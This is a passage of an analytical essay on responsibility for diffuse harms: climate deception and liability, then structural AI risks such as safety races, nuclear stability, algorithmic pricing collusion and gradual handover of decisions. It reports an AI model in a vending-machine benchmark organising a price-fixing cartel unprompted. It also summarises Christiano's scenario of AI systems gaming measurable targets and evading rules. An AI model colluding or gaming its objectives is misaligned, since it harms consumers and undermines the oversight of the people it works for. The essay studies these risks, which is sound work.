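Nobody has a good estimate of how much warming Exxon's campaign caused. *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023) quotes the climate scientist Jonathan Overpeck as saying that Exxon had done huge harm, and Natalie Mahowald of Cornell as asking how many thousands of lives had been lost or damaged because of its campaign. Neither put a number on the warming.

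The amount at stake is easier to calculate. The table compares actual fossil emissions from 1990 to 2026 with three alternatives, using the IPCC's figure of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. A cut of 2% a year is roughly Britain's average since 1990.

| What might have happened from 1990 | CO2 avoided by the end of 2026 | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts by 2% a year | 70 billion tonnes | 0.03°C |
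| The whole world stays at its 1990 level | 290 billion tonnes | 0.13°C |
| The whole world cuts by 2% a year | 535 billion tonnes | 0.24°C |

Blaming the deception for the full 0.24°C means assuming that every country, including the poorest, would otherwise have cut its emissions as fast as Britain did. The true figure is very likely lower. But the effect of delay grows with time, because in the third alternative the world would now be emitting about 11 billion tonnes a year instead of 38 billion.

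Raymond said in a 1997 speech in China that it was "highly unlikely" that waiting 20 years would affect temperatures in the middle of the next century, according to a book by the journalist Steve Coll quoted in Scientific American. He was badly wrong. If the world had cut emissions by 2% a year from 1997 to 2050, it would have emitted about 700 billion tonnes less over that period than if it had started in 2017. That comes to about 0.3°C less warming.

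Honesty would probably have achieved only part of this. More than a third of all fossil CO2 had already been emitted before the 1988 memo about emphasising uncertainty. China accounts for more than 60% of the growth in annual emissions since 1990, and opinion pieces in the *New York Times* can't have had much influence on how many coal plants China built. Lock-in would have slowed any change. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and senators could hold that view without doubting the science.

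Governments also didn't depend on Exxon for their information. Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists, so governments could learn as much from those scientists as from Exxon. Deception could confuse voters and give politicians an excuse, but it couldn't keep the facts from anyone in government who asked for them.

The comparison with tobacco supports the same conclusion. CBS News reports that Justice Elena Kagan said the Boulder case looks like a third chapter after the suits over cigarettes and opioids. Smoking among American adults has fallen from 42% in 1965 to about 11%, so the truth about a product can change behaviour a great deal, at least with the help of taxes and smoking bans. But drivers who learn about climate change lack the selfish reason to stop that smokers have, because nearly all of the damage falls on other people.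 Boulder's lawyer told the Supreme Court that under its deception claim the companies could go on selling as much fuel as properly informed consumers wanted to buy, which would probably have been nearly as much as they actually sold.

Informed voters might have made a bigger difference. In a survey experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. In the European Union, where organised denial was weaker, fossil emissions are more than a third below their 1990 level, while American emissions are only slightly below theirs. Denial can't explain the whole gap, because Europe also had less oil and coal of its own to defend, and East German industry collapsed soon after 1990. But if the United States had adopted a serious climate policy in the 1990s,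 solar panels might have become cheap a decade earlier, and China might then have built fewer coal plants. That possibility is the best argument that the deception did great harm, but nobody knows how to measure it.

The fossil fuel example still holds in a weaker form. People would have burned enough coal, oil and gas to change the climate considerably even if every company had told the truth, because the fuels were useful and the damage fell mostly on others. The history doesn't support the stronger claim that the damage happened without serious wrongdoing, at least from the late 1980s onwards.

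The deception also partly passes the one-actor test. If Exxon alone had been honest, coal companies and other oil companies would have had the same financial reason to spread doubt, and their trade associations could have continued without Exxon. But a structural factor has to influence well-meaning actors too, and a well-meaning company would not have misled the public for money. The people who chose to deceive are still to blame, even though incentives made it tempting.

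## Who is responsible when many contribute and none intends the harm?

An executive who lied about climate science is easy to blame, but most of the CO2 from fossil fuels came from people who deceived nobody, such as drivers, cooks, steelworkers and power station engineers. When people say that nobody is at fault for the warming from those emissions, they can mean that nobody intended the harm, that nobody's own act made a difference, or that nobody has to answer for it.

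Intending a harm, making a difference to whether it happens, and owing compensation for it don't always go together. A driver who falls asleep and kills a pedestrian didn't intend the death, but it wouldn't have happened if he had stayed awake. A soldier in a firing squad of ten intends the prisoner's death, but the prisoner would still die if that soldier alone held his fire. In many countries, an employer has to compensate a customer for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong. So although the harm from fossil fuels was mostly unintended, someone may still be responsible for it.

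### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

The American philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines taking a fuel-hungry car out on a sunny Sunday purely for pleasure. He accepts that climate change is serious and that governments have a duty to act on it. He denies only that the driver breaks a moral obligation. The most obvious such obligation is not to harm others, and his argument that the drive harms nobody has five steps:

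1. An act normally causes a harm only if it was necessary for the harm or sufficient to produce it.
2. The drive is not necessary. Freiman (2024) quotes his reason: "Global warming will still occur even if I do not drive just for fun." It isn't sufficient either, because one car can't change the climate.
3. An act that is neither can still count as a cause if the person intends the harm and the act is unusual. Suppose five people are pushing a car towards a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough. A sixth who joins in still harms the passenger.
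4. The Sunday driver does not intend to warm the planet, and driving is not unusual.
5. So the drive does not cause climate change or harm anyone.

Sinnott-Armstrong compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already about to flood. He doubts that the drive warms the planet at all. Even if it does, he argues, the harm comes from floods and heatwaves, and nobody can trace one of those to a single drive.

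The third step is the weakest. The teaching outline *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)* raises the case of someone who helps push the car for exercise, knowing there is a passenger. He doesn't intend the death, but he surely helps cause it. Lawyers can explain this without mentioning intention. Any three of the six pushers could have moved the car, and each is a necessary member of some group of three, so all six are causes.

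*What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018) defends the same conclusion about driving for fun. It compares greenhouse gases to oil, which is slimy although no single molecule of oil is even slightly slimy, and argues that the gases are likewise dangerous only in large quantities. Vance (2025) finds this argument compelling, but the physics counts against part of it. Each molecule of CO2 absorbs infrared radiation however many others there are. The warming is therefore a sum of tiny contributions, and the comparison with oil can work only if tiny amounts of warming do no harm.

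### Harms too small to notice

The philosopher Derek Parfit tested that idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a thousand torturers. At first, each has one victim and turns up that victim's pain by a thousand small notches. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the pain of all thousand victims by one notch. The victims end up in as much pain as before, but no torturer has made a noticeable difference to any of them.

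If only noticeable harms counted, every torturer under the new system would be innocent. Parfit thought this absurd. He concluded that people should ask both what their act does by itself and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm others.

Each torturer would have a strong reason not to press the button even without the malice that may seem to explain why we condemn him. The victims would suffer just as much if each torturer pressed it only to turn on his reading lamp, knowing what else it did.

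Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that some harms are imperceptible, such as taking one drop of water from each of a thousand men dying of thirst to fill a squirt gun. But he thinks a single drive makes nobody even slightly worse off, and he rejects the idea that joining a harmful group is wrong in itself. If everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, he thinks it isn't wrong for one more person to talk loudly, because the noise will be there anyway. This example relies on one more voice making no difference, so it doesn't support the claim that one more drive makes none.

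### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), whose paper is heavily indebted to Parfit's discussion, offers a way to count contributions that seem to do nothing. The blog post *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) summarises his approach with the example of buying a chicken. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25. After every 25 sales it orders another crate, and farmers raise another 25 birds. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a whole crate:

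expected effect = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold since its last order should therefore count the purchase as causing one bird's death. *Vagueness and Making a Difference* stresses that the argument depends on this ignorance. Someone who could see that the crate was half full would know that the purchase would not trigger another order.

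The same sum works for the Sunday drive. Thirty miles in a car that does 15 miles to the gallon takes two gallons of petrol and emits about 18 kilograms of CO2. A million such drives emit 18,000 tonnes, which do about $3.3 million of damage at $185 a tonne, the middle estimate of the social cost of carbon given earlier. Now suppose that 999,999 of the drives do nothing and one raises a river just enough to breach a flood wall:

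expected harm = 1/1,000,000 × $3.3 million = $3.30

If a million drives together do a given amount of damage, and drivers don't know which drives matter, the expected harm from each drive is the same whether all of them do equal damage or only some of them cause it.

Kagan argues that cases like Parfit's also contain hidden triggers. A victim asked after each notch whether he feels worse than at the start must eventually change his answer, so some notch must have made the difference. The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2011) replied that this doesn't follow. Pain may worsen gradually without any single notch making the victim worse off, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If no notch is a trigger, the expected harm of each notch can't be calculated by multiplying a large harm by a small chance of triggering it.

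Nefsky's criticism is strong against the claim that *every* case has a trigger. It does less to defend the Sunday driver, because many climate harms have thresholds. A flood wall holds or fails, and a person in a heatwave lives or dies. Nefsky also doesn't conclude that individuals can do as they like. In later work she argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference, as long as the result might fail to happen because too few people act that way.

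The chance of changing the order may also be much lower than one in 25. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) argues against the expected-harm reply on the ground that real supply chains have slack. If a shop orders a crate every Monday and throws away what it doesn't sell, one lost sale may only mean that it throws away one more chicken. If the chance of reducing the order by 25 chickens is one in 1,000, the expected effect is only a fortieth of a chicken.

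The air has no such slack, because every tonne emitted adds to warming, but the oil market has some. In the earlier example of leakage, other people burned a quarter of the oil that one country saved. If the same holds for a driver who stays at home, the trip not taken avoids about $2.50 of expected harm instead of $3.30.

The economist and philosopher John Broome argues, without relying on thresholds, that each emission does *expected* harm. In *Against Denialism* (2019), he points out that the atmosphere is so unstable that the exhaust from one drive will alter the weather in ways nobody can predict. It might cause a storm decades later or prevent one, and nobody will ever know what it did. But each drive still does expected harm, because more CO2 makes harm more likely on average.

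In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country take more than six months of healthy life from other people. He thinks people have a duty of justice not to cause this harm, which they can meet by offsetting their emissions, that is, by paying to prevent or remove an equal amount of CO2. A driver might object that the pleasure of driving was worth more than $3.30. That would be a good answer if the total of costs and benefits were all that mattered, but most people don't think they may take $3.30 from a stranger just because they would enjoy it more.

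Sinnott-Armstrong wants environmentalists to work on changing government policy instead of condemning drivers. The teaching outline objects that his argument seems to excuse political inaction too, because one vote or letter almost never changes a law. He could defend political action better by appealing to expected harm than by relying on his own premises. A one-in-a-million chance of securing a law that prevents 100 million tonnes of CO2 has an expected value of 100 tonnes prevented, as much as a typical American car emits in over 20 years. The same reasoning that counts against a Sunday drive therefore suggests that campaigning may matter much more than skipping the drive.

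### Responsibility without blame

Under the expected-harm approach, each person is still liable for their share of the damage. *Individual Obligations, Climate Change, and Shared Responsibility* calls this ordinary way of thinking the "causal liability model" and argues that it fits climate change badly. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known alternative in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011.

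Young's main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She can't find anything affordable near her job. She spends her savings on a car so she can live further out, and then can't pay the deposit on the flat she finds. Sandy may end up homeless even though every landlord and official treated her decently and followed the rules. Young calls this *structural injustice*, in which ordinary, accepted behaviour by many people puts some in serious danger while giving others more opportunities.

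Young thinks it is usually wrong to blame people merely for taking part. But those whose actions contribute to the process share a responsibility to change it, and because no one can do that alone, they have to organise. This duty concerns the future, so no one has to prove whose act caused which part of the harm. Her account still allows for blaming and punishing a landlord who breaks the law or a company that deceives its customers.

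How much a person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together. In the case of fossil fuels, an energy minister should do a lot, while a nurse who has to drive to a night shift should do little, perhaps only support a bus route. Victims have a responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change, though some readers will find this harsh.

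Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that people who have a duty to act and fail to do so year after year eventually have a past failure to answer for. If a forward-looking duty never led to blame, everyone could postpone it forever. Nussbaum seems right. Young's account explains why a driver in 1975 needn't feel guilty, but not why an energy minister who has done nothing since 1990 should escape blame.

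### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He called this the *problem of many hands*. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues (2012), using climate change as their example, define it as a troubling gap in how responsibility is distributed. A group may be responsible for an outcome even though it isn't reasonable to hold any one member responsible.

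In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer supervising the loading thought he had seen the crewman coming to close them, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for warning lights on the bridge, and managers had refused. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because English law required them to show that one sufficiently senior person was guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and courts can now convict a company for a gross failure in how its senior managers organised the work.

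A power company burns coal deliberately, whereas the ferry disaster was an accident, but the same gap in responsibility can arise inside the company. The engineer follows the schedule, the finance director compares costs, and the board relies on both. Treating the company as a single actor closes the gap, but this doesn't work for the world's drivers, who don't act as one organization.

### Tracing heat to a company

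Large companies also emit enough for researchers to estimate their effects. Callahan and Mankin (2025, *Nature*) did this for 111 of the biggest producers of fossil fuels and cement. They began with records of each company's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel. They ran a simple climate model once with all the world's emissions and once without the company's to see how much warming the company had added. They used larger climate models to work out how much hotter that warming had made the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they applied the historical relationship between very hot days and economic growth to estimate the income each region had lost.

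Extreme heat linked to emissions from 111 companies cost the world about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's emissions, which warmed the planet by about 0.025°C, very likely caused losses of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. The poorest tropical regions, which have emitted the least, lost the most relative to their income.

The top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom, and the last step is the least certain because many things besides heat affect growth. The study also leaves out the benefits of the fuel and the damage from floods, storms and rising seas. But 0.025°C is more than 200 times the lifetime contribution of the coal plant described earlier. In another 2025 *Nature* paper, Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 recent heatwaves and found that even the smallest of 180 producers had emitted enough to make possible 16 that would have been virtually impossible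 in the pre-industrial climate. Nobody can trace a heatwave to a Sunday drive, but Sinnott-Armstrong's argument doesn't extend to companies of this size.

These estimates measure the effects of a company's CO2, not how the world would differ if the company had never existed. If Chevron had left its oil in the ground, rivals would have made up part of the shortfall, as described earlier. That matters a great deal for preventing harm, but it is a poor excuse for causing it, just as a burglar can't defend himself by showing that another burglar would have robbed the same house.

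A better objection from oil companies is that their customers burned the fuel. About nine-tenths of the emissions that such studies assign to producers come from the use of their products after sale. The same tonne of CO2 could equally count against the driver, the carmaker or the government that built the road. A federal appeals court took a similar view in November 2026, when it temporarily blocked a California rule that would make companies report these emissions. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, the court reasoned that such reports concern the conduct of independent third parties. But the case was about free speech, so it doesn't decide who should pay for damage.

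Oil producers share responsibility with the people who burn the oil, because extraction and use depend on each other. Producers knew more than most of their customers, made large profits, and are few enough that charging them is practical. These are good reasons to charge them part of the cost, but they don't excuse everyone else. The size of the damage also doesn't determine how large a producer's share should be.

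### What the World Court decided about states

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The court said that treaties and customary international law require states to protect the climate. Customary law binds even states that leave a treaty. A state must use "due diligence", meaning the care one can reasonably expect of a government with its resources and knowledge. Due diligence includes regulating private companies.

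The court also limited the freedom that governments seemed to have under the Paris Agreement. They choose their own targets, but each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. A state that fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be breaking international law, and the court listed producing fossil fuels, subsidizing them and licensing exploration as possible examples.

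The court rejected several governments' argument that climate change has too many causes for the usual rules on state responsibility to apply. It said that scientists can determine each state's contribution to total emissions and that one state can be responsible even though others also contributed. Due diligence concerns what a government does, so a small country can fail in its duty even if its emissions have too small an effect on temperature to measure. Compensation is harder to obtain, because the state seeking it must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and its losses.

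The opinion isn't binding, and the court did not find any particular state at fault. A country that wants compensation still needs a court with authority over the case, and most large emitters can refuse to accept that authority.

### Charging producers without proving fault

Two American states tried to charge fossil fuel producers directly. Vermont passed the first *climate superfund* law in May 2024, after severe floods the previous summer, and New York enacted its own that December. Both laws were modeled on a federal law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. As Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change* (2026) explains, New York imposed strict liability, under which a company owes money even if it did nothing wrong.

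The law covered companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. Together they would have paid $75 billion over 25 years, each in proportion to its emissions, for projects such as better drains and stronger roads. A company responsible for a tenth of the emissions covered would have owed about $300 million a year.

Two federal judges have struck down New York's law. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 states and several industry groups, and on 23 September Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. New York argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating them. Both judges held that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the state law and that charging companies for activities abroad interferes with foreign policy.

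They relied heavily on a 2021 appeals court decision against New York City, which had sued five oil companies. In Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026), the law professor Patrick Parenteau said that Sannes was not bound by that decision and that other courts had criticised it severely. New York appealed on 23 October. The rulings concern whether a state has the power to charge the companies, so they don't show that the companies owe nothing.

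Vermont's law is still in force while a court considers challenges to it, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*. WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer told the court nobody can trace harm in Vermont to any particular source of emissions. He is right that no one can follow oil from a Texas well to a particular Vermont flood, but the law divides costs by share of emissions, so it doesn't require this. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* notes that a broad Supreme Court ruling against Boulder could undermine both Vermont's and New York's laws.

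Thirteen other states considered similar bills in 2026. Athena Hollins, who introduced Minnesota's bill, estimates that climate change could cost Minnesotans $20 billion or more by 2040 (*Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back*, Mother Jones, 2026). If the state can't charge producers for part of that, taxpayers and people whose homes flood will pay it, whether or not they burned much fuel.

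## Which risks from AI have the same form?

An AI risk has the same form as global warming if serious harm would remain even if the largest actor behaved as well as a competent, well-meaning actor could. Researchers have described many candidates, and most work in one of three ways. Competition can push developers to take less care. AI can change the circumstances in which other people make decisions. And people can hand decisions over to AI a few at a time until they can't easily take them back.

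### Competition that trades away caution

An AI company that spends another six months on safety testing can lose customers to a less careful rival, just as a steelmaker can if it pays to cut its emissions. If every company expects this, they all skip the extra testing.

The usual early example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

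That account dates from February 2019. In November the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a more complicated one, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path.

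The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then wait one second before braking, because a false alarm could make it brake violently for no reason. The car was still doing 39 miles an hour when it hit her. Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched that off whenever its software was driving.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor and did not mention competition in its statement of probable cause. The evidence for competitive pressure comes from journalists. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort report, citing employees and documents, that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress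 the chief executive on a ride planned for around April. Business Insider also reported that Uber's cars had trouble driving 13 miles between interventions by the backup driver. In California in 2017, Waymo's cars averaged more than 5,500 miles between interventions and General Motors' about 1,200.

Engineers that far behind had a strong reason to want a smooth ride. But Waymo was competing in the same market, and its cars needed far less help. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to develop much as earlier technologies did. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they see the contrast between Waymo and less cautious firms as a sign that markets often reward caution.

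The crash also fails the one-actor test. Uber alone could have left Volvo's braking system switched on or made sure that its drivers watched the road, and either might well have saved the woman's life. So the crash is better described as an accident with a structural cause than as a structural risk. A reader who commented on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* thought even "accident" was too lenient a word, because the engineers must have realised that switching off the braking system made the car less safe.

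### A pledge to pause

Newer evidence comes from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In September 2023, one of them, Anthropic, published a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

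Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so the world could become less safe if only one paused. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

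Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. It had hoped that its capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. The political climate in the United States had also turned against regulation. No single company could meet some of the strictest requirements, such as security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model, which the research organisation RAND had judged "currently not possible".

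Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The table covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

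| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
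| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on a careful company. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also said that the company may pause in cases its promises don't cover, and the July 2026 version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

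The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the 2026 change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. An insider's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. If so, the change was a smaller reversal than it looked, and the original promise was weaker than many people had believed.

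Anthropic's explanation is good evidence of how a developer reasons about competition, but it doesn't prove that competition forced the change, because a company that only wanted to keep selling its models would give the same reason.

Anthropic's actions later in the year count against the idea that a developer has no choice. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting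 that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this story, and the method works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. But his account is plausible, and it means that competition alone doesn't determine how careful a company is.

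Six weeks is also a short delay, and other developers can keep training in the meantime. Amodei wants legislation to set a pace for everyone. The weakest claim in the argument from competition is therefore that a careful developer *can't* hold back. The claim that its restraint won't make the whole industry safe is much stronger.

### Nuclear forces that can no longer hide

AI can also make harm more likely without playing any part in the harmful act. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear scenario, a state that fears AI will expose its hidden missiles and submarines has a reason to use them early in a crisis. Its rival can expect this, and so has a reason to strike even sooner.

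The best evidence concerns whether a rival could find a country's nuclear weapons, and much of it predates modern AI. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses declassified documents and interviews to argue that the United States had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles better than most scholars assumed. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that better sensors and more accurate missiles are making it harder to protect nuclear weapons by hiding them or burying them in concrete.

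But finding most of an enemy's weapons isn't enough. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Even at 99% per submarine, the rival has roughly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can destroy dozens of cities. Few governments would take that risk. Edward Geist of RAND adds, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), that states can use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors as well as to search for its weapons.

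But the danger may exist even if the search would fail. After workshops with nuclear and AI experts, Geist and Lohn (2018) concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that the effect of a state's AI depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. A state that only thinks its submarines can be tracked has the same reason to fire early as one whose submarines really can be. A rival that decides against building a tracking system can't easily reassure that state, because nobody can prove they have no secret software.

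Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar pressure in computer security. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, governments have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. Both arguments are plausible, but no public evidence shows that AI has yet made any government more ready to launch nuclear weapons.

### High prices without a cartel

Pricing software offers much better evidence because economists can run experiments on it. Competing firms are not allowed to agree to keep prices high, and authorities who suspect a cartel usually have to prove an agreement. Two firms that let software set their prices might end up charging cartel prices without any agreement.

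In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in a simulated market. Two firms sold similar products, and each let a simple learning program choose among 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries actions and gradually favours those that have produced the best results. Each program could see both firms' prices from the previous round, but they couldn't send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

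Calvano and colleagues measured the result as follows:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If firms would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a perfect cartel, firms that earn 140 have a profit gain of 80%, because they get 40 of the possible 50 in extra profit. In most of the simulations the gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main set-up, and fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

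To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to high prices over the next several rounds. The undercutting usually didn't pay. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels stop their members from cutting prices.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A firm that changed its prices every minute would take almost a year to play 500,000 rounds, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long. The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices ended up much closer to the competitive level when programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged.

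Petrol stations in Germany provide evidence from a real market. They have had to report every price change to the authorities since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which first appeared in 2020. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that had suddenly begun to change prices more often, in smaller steps, or faster after a rival's change. Stations that adopted the software might differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so Assad and colleagues used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt it.

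In the 2020 version, adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average at stations with nearby competitors, but didn't raise them at stations without any. In local markets with only two stations, margins didn't change if one station adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the software had to learn.

If the software were simply better at predicting demand, stations without competitors would also have gained from it. They didn't, which suggests that the software weakened competition. The main weakness of this evidence is that Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software. They also couldn't look inside it, so they can't be sure that it learned to punish price cuts as the simulated programs did.

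Later experiments have weakened the objection about learning time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised 2025), language models set prices in a similar simulated market and reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simulated trading programs also came to earn more than competition would allow, some by punishing aggressive trading and others because they had learned badly and all avoided the same profitable trades.

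In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a cruder case in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*. The company had told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to make money from a simulated vending-machine business. The model persuaded its AI competitors to form an ordinary price-fixing cartel, which no human had suggested.

Shared pricing software is a different problem. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of using rival landlords' private data to push rents up. In 2025 the company agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to restrict its use of such data. The case fails the one-actor test because a single firm was at the centre of the arrangement and could change it.

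In a German town with two petrol stations, either station could have prevented the 28% increase by refusing the software. Neither had a reason to, because both earned more at drivers' expense. Across the country, one station's refusal would have made almost no difference. This case is probably the clearest evidence so far that AI, in a broad sense that includes simple pricing programs, can do structural harm. The harm is modest compared with a nuclear war, and station owners could undo it by switching the software off.

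### Handing over decisions step by step

Writers who worry about a gradual handover to AI fear something much harder to undo. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI is easiest to train to pursue goals that people can measure. For example, a police force can reward a system for reducing reported crime more easily than for preventing crime. At first, the system lowers reported crime by preventing crime. As systems become more capable, they find ways to lower the reports without making anyone safer, such as discouraging victims from coming forward.

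Christiano expected companies and governments to behave much the same way. Profits and approval ratings would keep rising, and people would get richer for a while. Some would notice that the figures no longer matched what they cared about, and they might fix the worst cases with new rules. But the systems would eventually find ways around those rules too, and people would gradually lose the ability to steer society, without a moment when AI visibly took over.

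Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put more weight on competition than on measurement. In a 2021 essay he described *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which continue no matter who takes part. He imagined companies using AI to do more and more of their managers' work. If a company's board refuses to automate and keeps people in charge of every decision, the company becomes slower than its competitors. It then loses investors, and less cautious companies take its customers. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as the avalanche.

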